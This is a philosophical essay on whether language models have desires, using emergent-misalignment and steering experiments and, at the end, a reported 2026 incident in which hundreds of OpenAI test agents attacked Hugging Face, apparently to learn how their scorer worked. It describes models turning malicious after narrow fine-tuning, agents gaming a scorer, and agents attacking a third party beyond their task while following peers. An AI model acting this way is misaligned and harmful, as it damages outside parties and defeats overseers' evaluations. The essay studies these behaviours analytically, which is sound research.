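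In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect, in which narrow training changes behavior broadly, is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model first suggested robbing a bank.

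Malice of this kind is a broad disposition that nobody trained for directly, though it is more like a whole character than a single desire. To find its basis, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes activations as sums of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

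The most effective feature was one the researchers called "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Although they had searched a long list for features with these effects, the ten they found worked on models fine-tuned on quite different subjects, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of one training set.

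Ten features may have worked because the malice has several partly separate bases, or because all ten directions feed into one mechanism later in the network. We can't distinguish these explanations by steering with one feature at a time.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the basis of the malice in a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the same speaker as careful. Since only the instruction changed, the differences in activation had to come from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences produced largely overlapping groups of directions.

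Nadaf then removed this group of directions from the activations at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice. None of the resulting model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after normal fine-tuning. Removing a random group of the same size made no difference. Nadaf also added the directions to the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers became more common as the size of the addition increased, reaching 45.4%, while random additions of the same size had no such effect.

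The directions appear to be both necessary and sufficient, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The model may have stayed harmless on other questions only because it had not learned the bad advice it would have generalized from. Because Nadaf removed the directions during training, this part of the experiment is mainly about structuring causes. It shows what was needed for training to produce a malicious model, which may differ from what such a model uses when it answers a question.

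Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition afterwards by editing the weights in three ways, but it survived each time. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the relevant activity formed again in the directions that Nadaf had cleared. The rest of the network evidently rebuilt it. So the directions in the activations mattered a great deal, but no small set of weights seems to have been essential.

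### The same trait from different insides

*Three Theses about Dispositions* relies on cases in which one disposition has two bases. Experiments on emergent misalignment may have produced such a case. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed nearly the same direction for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues replied in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that this holds only for datasets in similar formats.

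Li and colleagues compared directions in versions of the model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, using a measure of similarity that is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing the insecure-code version's direction from the medical version made its misaligned answers more common. Removing the medical version's own direction made them less common.

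Both versions began as the same network and both became misaligned, yet the direction that mattered in one was no guide to the other. This counts against identifying misalignment with a single direction. But it is not a clear case of multiple realization, because the two versions may not have had the same disposition. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model gave its most malicious answers to questions whose activations in the original model were close to those of the fine-tuning examples. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. A model that had been told to act evil did not show this pattern. So "misaligned" may cover several dispositions that different inputs set off, as "fragile" might cover both a glass that cracks when knocked and one that cracks when heated.

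Models X and Y may still share large-scale structure of the kind reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which compared features before and after harmful fine-tuning in several models. In all of them, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, and features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. However, researchers categorized the features by describing what activates them, so some of the similarity may lie in the descriptions rather than the models.

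An experiment on games is a better counterpart to X and Y. Ferraz and colleagues had four models play 144 simple games in which two players each choose between two actions. For each game, they calculated the incentive to choose one action over the other as the difference between their average payoffs against an opponent who picks at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), a player who cooperates gets 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects, while a player who defects gets 4 or 2 in the same cases. Defecting is therefore worth 3 on average and cooperating 2, so the incentive to defect is 1.

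A probe could read from every model's activations which action the incentive favored. In the three models that answer without first reasoning at length, it could also read single payoffs, though a single payoff is a poor guide to which action is better. So finding something with a probe does not show that the model uses it. To test for use, the researchers checked whether the internal signal predicted a model's choice better than the actual incentive did alone.

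Two of the models were versions of Qwen2.5, a base model and one trained further to follow instructions. They made almost the same choices. The instruction-trained version chose the action that game theory recommends more often when its internal signal was stronger, by about five percentage points for a typical difference in strength. The base version showed no reliable connection. The effect is small and only a correlation, but it suggests that two models with nearly the same inclinations can reach their choices through different internal processes.

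Different interventions on one model can have similar effects too. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its original weights. Adding the task vector for a trait to the weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) proposes calculating the change in weights from a steering direction in the activations, without fine-tuning. If this works, a researcher could produce the same trait by fine-tuning, by steering the activations, or by editing the weights directly.

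These methods may match on the inputs a researcher tests and differ elsewhere. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 0.4, and picks option A when its weighted sum is above 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.8 and the unit does not pick A. We can raise the sum to 1.2, so that it does, either by adding 0.4 to the sum or by raising the second weight to 0.8. But if the inputs are 2 and 0, the unit with the added 0.4 has a sum of 1.2 and picks A, while the unit with the new weight has a sum of 0.8 and doesn't. Both interventions produce the narrow disposition to pick A when both inputs are 1, but the broad dispositions they produce differ. So the fact that several methods can produce a trait is evidence of multiple realization only if someone has compared the results over a wide range of inputs.

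### Is the steered state one the model normally uses?

Producing a behavior by imposing a preference does not show that a preference caused that behavior before the intervention. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines how language models favor some numbers even when several are equally good answers. The researchers edited the activations to impose a new preference and traced how the edit affected the choice. They say their explanation covers only the imposed preference. They leave open how training produced the model's own favorites and which parts of the network are needed for choosing a number.

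One way to narrow the gap is to look for the state when nobody is steering. The direction Gilg and colleagues used to change choices also predicted them in ordinary runs. Similarly, *Knowingly Wrong* reports that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector, the more strongly the model showed the trait. But a direction can predict behavior well without being equally good for steering. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells, who found that directions for personality traits were effective as probes but weaker for steering. A direction that predicts a trait may only accompany its cause, like the rise in the metal rod's electrical conductivity.

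The direction may also represent something other than what the researcher intended. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on preferences between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones. The model may prefer true statements, or the direction may represent something broader, such as whether an answer is good, and what the researchers call preference may be only part of it.

Steering often has side effects, because directions for different traits can overlap. Suppose one trait has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 along the second direction adds 3 to the first activation, which is the reading for the first trait. *VSPO* (2026) notes that recent work has found such entanglement between traits, and that steering results depend heavily on the layer, the strength and how researchers build the direction.

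Strong steering can also damage the model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which way the researchers had steered agreed that the emotional tone had moved as intended. Steering toward joy left the text fluent, but steering toward anger produced mostly garbled profanity. This is weak evidence that the model was angry, because an angry person can still argue and make plans, and anger usually affects which arguments and plans they make.

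The size of an effect is also hard to interpret. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models toward emotions such as calm and desperation. All nine changed in the expected direction, but similar pushes produced a measured change of about 17 in one case and 7,591 in another. The paper attributes much of this variation to how each model's activations are spread out, not to how strongly the model represents the emotion. So we can't conclude from a larger measured change that one model's desire is stronger than another's.

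Random directions are a useful but limited control. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) had the model Gemma 4 12B rate survey items about malevolent and benevolent motives from 1 to 6. Pushing the activations along a direction for a motive shifted the ratings gradually, while a random push of the same size destroyed the output. This result shows that not every push shifts the ratings, but directions for other, related ideas might still do so. Testing those directions would be a more demanding control. Changing how a model rates malice on a survey is also very different from making it act out of malice.

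### Can we find any algorithm in any network?

Some researchers want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and not only that some direction affects its output. Suppose someone thinks X first works out whether a deletion would shorten the program, and recommends the deletion if it would. To test this, she needs a map that links "would shorten" to the aspect of X's activations that stands for it. She runs X on one program that the deletion would shorten and one that it would not, and swaps that aspect between the runs. If repeated swaps change X's recommendations as the algorithm predicts, she can claim that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

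Finding such a map is not enough to show that a desire is a cause if the map can be as complicated as we like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm is then an abstraction of almost any network. They assume, roughly, that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that suitable activations can produce any of the possible outputs.

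If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the pattern and compute whether the deletion would shorten the program. After the swap, it can convert the result into activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this in practice. They used language models with random weights and a task that requires completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An untrained model cannot do this, but with a powerful enough map, the swaps matched an algorithm for the task 100% of the time. Anyone could use the same method to find a desire for short code in a network that has never produced a line of code.

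The natural reply is to allow only simple maps. The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, which can do little more than rotate and stretch the activations. Steering by a fixed direction is even more limited, because the researcher adds the same numbers whatever the input is and so can't build a calculation into the intervention. Sutter and colleagues accept that linear maps avoid the problem, but point out that using them assumes that networks store information linearly. There is growing evidence that networks don't always do this, and a researcher who allows only linear maps would miss anything stored another way.

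*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of maps and interventions as part of the claim that a system carries out a computation. It also notes that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that affected behavior and was represented non-linearly. This made linear maps a reasonable working assumption, though the lack of non-linear examples is weak evidence if researchers had mostly tried linear maps.

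Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can combine unrelated features into something that passes for the variable the researcher was looking for. One map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more powerful maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for spurious pathways of this kind.

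The complexity of the map may itself be informative. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps could achieve a perfect match as training went on, which suggests that training had moved part of the calculation from the map into the network. We could then treat causal abstraction as a matter of degree, and take an abstraction more seriously the less of the calculation its map does. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to trade for simplicity, but we face a similar problem whenever we choose between a simple theory and a more complex one that fits slightly better.

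### Which theories do these results test?

No result of this kind could refute the exclusion principle. Steering a model always changes its activations, so someone who thinks that only the basis is a cause can accept every experiment, as Baumgartner predicted. Armstrong could say that the researchers have found the property that the disposition is identical to, and Jackson and Pettit could say that the researchers have found what the desire programs for.

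Ramsey, Stich and Garon made a riskier claim when they denied that anything stored in this distributed way could play its own part in producing an output. The preference direction is spread over many units, but changing it had a large and fairly specific effect, while a random change of the same size had none. This counts against their general claim. But these experiments changed overall liking, or a whole character. None separated two desires like Alice's on a run where both were present, which is the case Ramsey and colleagues cared about most.

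The results also bear on the view that causes should be proportional to their effects. The maze experiment is the clearest case, because the researchers changed the exact activations and the location of the cheese separately. A similar test of a desire would compare networks that lack the desire with many that share it but have different weights. Engineers could do this by retraining a model from different random starting points, though this would be very expensive for the largest models.

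The preference direction gives representationalists some encouragement, because it looks more like an inner evaluation than dispositionalism requires. Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism would have been equally compatible with Gilg and colleagues finding nothing. If the two versions of Qwen2.5 really do make the same choices through different internal processes, Schwitzgebel should say that they want the same things, as far as these games go. A representationalist could say that only one of them is acting on the incentive. Further measurements of the models' activations would not settle which use of the word "want" is right.

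## When is a model's behavior well explained by what it wants?

If people can agree about every measurement of a model and still disagree about what it wants, we need some other way to decide when to explain its behavior by its desires. One approach is to check whether language models satisfy the leading theories of desire.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They collect five conditions from different theories of representation. To count as a representation, an internal state should carry information about the world, help to produce the system's behavior, take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training. They argue that language models meet all five. In one of their main examples, researchers trained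 a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe then classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

But a system can represent a board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think that to have desires, a model also needs stable dispositions to act, so that its outputs are best explained as promoting its goals. They find some signs of this in how models play games, but conclude that the evidence is not decisive.

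Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a firmer conclusion because they ask about language agents, such as the characters in Smallville, rather than language models alone. One theory they consider, Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. The character who planned a Valentine's Day party easily meets this standard, since little besides a desire to hold the party unites the many conversations she had that day. Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism requires states that have content, have causal powers, and mostly obey our ordinary generalizations about belief and desire. The sentence about the party in the character's file seems to meet all three conditions.

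Not every theory of desire gives this result. If desire requires pleasure, and language agents feel none, they have no desires. Psychofunctionalists define desire by its role in a scientific theory of the human mind, and a language agent may be too unlike a human to have a state with that role.

The party planner is an easy case because her goal is written in her file. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss a more ambitious project called propositional interpretability, citing the philosopher David Chalmers among others. The project aims to attribute beliefs, desires and similar attitudes to language models in order to predict and steer them better. Researchers who pursue it usually look for these attitudes in a model's activations.

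These positions differ over whether a desire needs causal power. Fodor's conditions explicitly require it. Goldstein and Levinstein require it of the representations, and their evidence is that a model's outputs would change if its activations did. This shows only counterfactual dependence, which is the easiest test of causation to pass. People who search a model's activations for desires generally require causal power too, because they want to find something they can use to change the model's behavior. Interpretationism does not require it, and neither does Schwitzgebel's view, on which only the pattern of dispositions matters.

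The argument about fragility threatens these theories differently. If a desire spread over X's weights cannot cause anything, Fodor has to say it is not a desire. Schwitzgebel can say that X still has the desire, or at least a borderline one if X feels nothing, and that the only open question is what the desire explains.

### Why behavior might have to come first

Friedman and Duede think that searching for desires among activations is too fragile a method to answer the questions people care about, such as whether they can trust a model. They describe researchers as listing the features of an attitude, finding an internal state, and checking it against the list. But several attitudes may fit the same list.

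The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan everything on that assumption, without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe that separates the statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false could give the same readings whether the model believes the statements or only accepts them. To tell which attitude the model has, we would have to change the stakes and watch what it does.

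The same problem arises for desire. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is active whenever X chooses the shorter of two programs. X may want short code, or it may want to give users what they seem to like, and most of the users in her sample may like short code. The two desires would lead to different choices only in a conversation with a user who likes long, explicit programs, and the researcher has to think of including one.

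Researchers' expectations can also bias what they find. Friedman and Duede point out that in the Othello model, probes for whether a square was black or white gave very different results from probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move. An early probe for truth failed on sentences containing "not" because its makers had trained it only on affirmative ones. Later probes avoided many of these problems, so the failures show only that the method needs care.

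Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Krakauer and colleagues also described fish that use a weak electric field to find objects in the dark. Researchers had tested these fish with electrical signals that covered the whole body. Others then watched the fish hunt and realized that such signals come mostly from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. Testing with narrow signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

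Friedman and Duede think a language model's natural environment is a conversation. They suggest varying the model's training, its standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation is in its input. They think researchers should use internal methods to test hypotheses that come from behavior.

It seems right to study behavior first. The study that found a preference direction in Gemma-3-27B followed this order, since the researchers recorded thousands of choices before they trained a probe. But behavior is also unreliable evidence. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models often misdescribe what they are doing and might behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them. Two models might then behave alike in every test but differ when nobody is watching, and we might be able to detect this in advance only from their activations.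 Friedman and Duede also say that researchers can study behavior in this way while largely setting aside whether models have mental states. So we may learn a great deal from their method about what a model will do without learning when we should add that it wants something.

### Is the model only playing a part?

Some skeptics think we should never say that a model wants something. A language model learned to continue text by a huge number of authors, and they think it is still only producing what a certain sort of character would say next. If the input describes a helpful assistant, the model writes an assistant's lines. On this view, a model that writes short code doesn't want short code, just as an actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland.

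*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) replies to two general strategies for debunking claims about the minds of language models. The first argues that a model probably lacks an ability if it does well on some tasks but fails on others that the same ability should cover. The second explains the model's behavior by a cause that does not involve a mind. The claim that models only play parts belongs with the second strategy, because it explains why a model talks as if it wanted things without supposing that it does.

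Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model's failures may have a better explanation than a missing ability. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in a few pieces rather than as separate letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make predictable mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the man in the story was Noah, and we do not conclude from this that they cannot understand questions.

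Grzankowski and colleagues also object that both strategies tend to assume what they are supposed to prove. This applies to the claim about parts, since the way X came to talk about short code counts against its having the desire only if no real desire could arise that way. But a girl may take up football by copying her brother and end up loving it. Grzankowski and colleagues recommend attributing beliefs and desires to models by default when they behave as if they had them, and withdrawing the attribution if good evidence against it turns up. They advise much more caution about consciousness because, on many theories, it requires more than belief or desire does.

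This default sets a low bar for attributing desires, and it helps more in deciding whether X has desires at all than in explaining a particular action. But I agree that a history of imitation does not settle the matter. We can tell an actor's desires from his character's by how he behaves outside the part. An actor playing Macbeth does not look for a throne after the performance, and he leaves if the theater catches fire, though Macbeth would have stayed to fight. We can look for similar limits in a model by changing the character it plays and seeing which preferences remain.

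The Gemma experiments partly support the skeptic. The model's preferences changed with the character it played, but steering along the same direction worked for every character tested. An actor can say Macbeth's lines without any part of him weighing whether to seize the crown, whereas the model seems to weigh options on behalf of whichever character it is playing. It may be best to say that X wants short code for as long as it plays the assistant. On this view, the role explains why X has the desire, and the desire explains the recommendation.

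### Thermostats, chameleons and rabbits

A skeptic might object that we can tell such a story about anything. We could say that a thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room to be at 68 degrees and thinks that closing the switch will warm it. But the philosopher Jonathan Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that the switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. That rule covers everything the thermostat does, and we can state it without mentioning 68 degrees or a desire. When a single mechanism covers all the behavior like this, Bennett thinks the story about goals is false, not just unnecessary.

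Bennett's test, which he calls the unity condition, is that a goal must unite a range of behavior that no single mechanistic rule covers. A chameleon that catches flies with its tongue looks as if it wants to eat them. But if we found that one simple mechanism aimed its tongue based on the fly's position, Bennett expects most of us would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

An animal that hunts rabbits, by contrast, may run, dig, climb or keep still, in response to a sight, a smell or a sound. These situations have in common only that the animal has evidence that some movement would get it food. So we can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, even if we cannot predict which muscles it will use. Bennett says that this justifies explaining the behavior by a goal, whether or not the generalizations behind the explanation are causal. He also treats the justification as a matter of degree,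 so that talk of goals is permissible but not very good if a few mechanisms cover the behavior, and fully justified if there are thousands.

Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be acting on a desire. Bennett replied that the creature passes the test if many different clues lead to the same movement. If the same sort of stimulus always sets the movement off, few people have a strong intuition that the creature is pursuing a goal. The test depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows of it. Donald Davidson had misread Bennett as saying that an animal would lose its desires when we discovered the mechanism.

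X seems to pass this test. It shortens programs in many languages, praises brevity in prose, and plans its own work to avoid extra files. If we found that it did all this only when the word "tidy" appeared in the request, we would stop attributing the desire to it, as we did with the chameleon. Bennett counts a family of cases as one mechanism only if they differ in the settings of a few parameters, so X is not a single mechanism just because every step in it consists of multiplying and adding. We can't predict anything from that description until we add billions of weights, and then it covers X's arithmetic and poetry as well.

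### Does spreading a desire out make it more useful?

How well a desire explains behavior depends on how varied the situations and responses are, not on how widely the desire's basis is spread. A network can have many weights without having many mechanisms. For example, an engineer could train a network with a million weights to close a switch at 66 degrees and open it at 70. Every weight might take part, yet that one rule would still cover everything the network did. The party planner's goal is in one sentence in one file, and it explains a great variety of behavior.

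Having many mechanisms that produce the same result is also not enough for a desire to explain behavior well. Suppose X has 50 separate habits, one for each of 50 programming languages, and each makes its code shorter. "X wants short code" summarizes these habits, but it gives us no reason to expect short code in a language for which X has no habit. We can test whether X has only these habits by giving it one program to shorten in each of ten new languages. If X would shorten about half of such programs without a habit, the chance that it would shorten all ten is (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If it does shorten all ten, the desire explains its behavior much better than the 50 habits do.

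So having more mechanisms makes a desire explanation more useful only if they keep working toward the same end in new situations. Bennett partly builds this into his test by requiring that the system act as it does because it thinks this is the way to get what it wants, which rules out a set of fifty blind habits.

Even if a single preference direction drives Gemma's choices, it probably isn't a mechanism that makes talk of desire false. The direction responds to tasks on very different subjects, and nobody has found a simpler feature of the text that all the preferred tasks share. This is like the case of Peacocke's creature when many clues lead to one movement. If somebody found a simpler shared feature, such as a few cheerful words that raise the reading along this direction whatever the task is, the explanation by preference would look much weaker.

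None of this shows that the desire is a single cause. The more varied the mechanisms behind X's behavior are, the more useful it is to summarize them as a desire for short code, but the harder it is to believe that the summary refers to a single thing in X.

### Telling a desire from its rivals

A good explanation by desire should predict cases other than the ones that suggested it. In one of Bennett's examples, a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. The monkey may want the others to climb trees, or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard. Both desires usually lead to the same cry, so we learn which one the monkey has from a case where they would lead to different behavior. If the monkey sometimes calls when it can see that all the others are already in trees, a desire for them to climb does not explain the call.

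With a language model, we also need to exclude explanations that do not mention desires, or that mention only somebody else's. These usually agree about what the model did and disagree about what would have changed it:

| Explanation of X's recommendation to delete a function | What should change the recommendation |
|---|---|
| X wants short code | Evidence that the deletion would make the program longer |
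| X is imitating similar text | A setting in which programmers usually write at length |
| The prompt has given X a role | Removing the role or replacing it with another |
| X has a habit of deleting functions that a program calls only once | A second call to the function |

To test whether X has only the habit, we need a program for which the habit and the desire would lead X to different recommendations. Take the earlier program with one call to the function, where deleting the function cuts seven lines to five. Suppose that the pasted lines now need three more lines to work, making eight. If X wants short code and can count, it should recommend keeping the function. If X has only the habit, it should still recommend deleting the function.

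Some of these explanations can be true together. Imitation may explain how X came to want short code, and a role may explain why it wants short code in this conversation. We need to choose between the explanations only when they predict different behavior. If X recommends longer programs as soon as the surrounding text looks like the work of programmers who write long code, even after the user asks for brevity, then imitation explains its behavior better than a desire for short code does.

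A desire also doesn't have to explain everything someone does. A person who wants to save money may still buy coffee out of habit. Similarly, if X checks the length of the program in most cases but deletes certain functions without checking, we can explain most of its recommendations by the desire and a few by the habit. But we should not explain a recommendation by the desire if X would have made the same recommendation after a change that should have mattered to the desire.

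### Why did OpenAI's agents join an attack?

A real incident shows how hard these standards are to meet. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark of computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, nearly all of them copies of one internal research model. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand the scorer, the program that marked the agents' work, rather than a wish to steal answers.

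The agents' circumstances help make sense of this motive. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. They had found another way to produce the correct final answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Stolen solutions would have been of little use to an agent that thought its task had no solution, while details of the scorer might have shown it how to get its answer accepted. METR reports that OpenAI had not in fact switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. We therefore need the false belief as well as the desire to explain what they did, as we would expect from Stalnaker's definition of desire.

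More direct evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which the investigators could read. They took the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label each one's reasons for joining. An agent could have several labels:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
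| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures alone do not favor the scorer by much. Since 97 of the 100 agents had one of the top two labels and 89 had the other, at least 86 had both. They were in the same position as Alice, who wanted both to send e-mail and to see her assistant. The labeling model also chose a main motive for each agent, picking the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts for some reason other than finding a solution.

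The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. They also found that the labeling model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose reasoning it was reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, likewise reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason in the agents' reasoning, but he was summarizing the same analysis, so his report is not independent evidence.

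Even perfect labels would only record what the agents wrote, which may differ from what caused them to act. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited its peers' participation as well as the impossible task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the agents' shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped only to find something interesting to share. Perhaps many joined because the others had, and mentioned the scorer because everyone on the board was discussing it. The 100 agents were mostly copies of one model that had read the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 100 strangers would be.

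By Bennett's test, the agents' wider behavior is good evidence that they wanted to beat the scorer, but weaker evidence that this desire is why each of them joined this particular attack. In the days before the attack, the agents had worked on several very different ways of getting the scorer to accept their answers, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn more about the scorer. It is hard to see what these actions had in common except the goal of getting answers past the scorer. The wish to learn how the scorer worked was a means to that goal.

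Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the agents had failed to find much information about the scorer, as we would expect if they had wanted that information. But many agents, including the main organizers, stopped running at about the same time, so activity would probably have fallen anyway.

To confirm the motive, researchers would have to run the same model again in a sealed imitation of the original setting and change one thing at a time. The main explanations predict different results:

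| Change | If agents wanted to understand the scorer | If they wanted solutions | If they were following the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince them that the target holds nothing about the scorer | Far fewer join | Little change | Little change |
| Convince them that the target holds no solutions | Little change | Far fewer join | Little change |
| Hide from each agent that others are joining | Little change | Little change | Far fewer join |

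METR could not do this because it had no access to the main model. OpenAI said that its own researchers had none either, because the company had shut the model down and restricted it after the incident. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behavior or whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. If we knew that training had rewarded the model for getting past scorers, we would have a reason to expect the same motive in other tests, including those with no message board or crowd to follow.

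If the labels for main motives are right, and each agent joined only because of its main motive, the change in the first row should stop about 60% of agents and the change in the second about 30%. The real effects would probably be smaller, because an agent that lost interest in the scorer might still join for the solutions. Researchers would also need to remove both attractions at once. If most agents still joined, neither desire would explain the attack well, even if the agents had mentioned it often.
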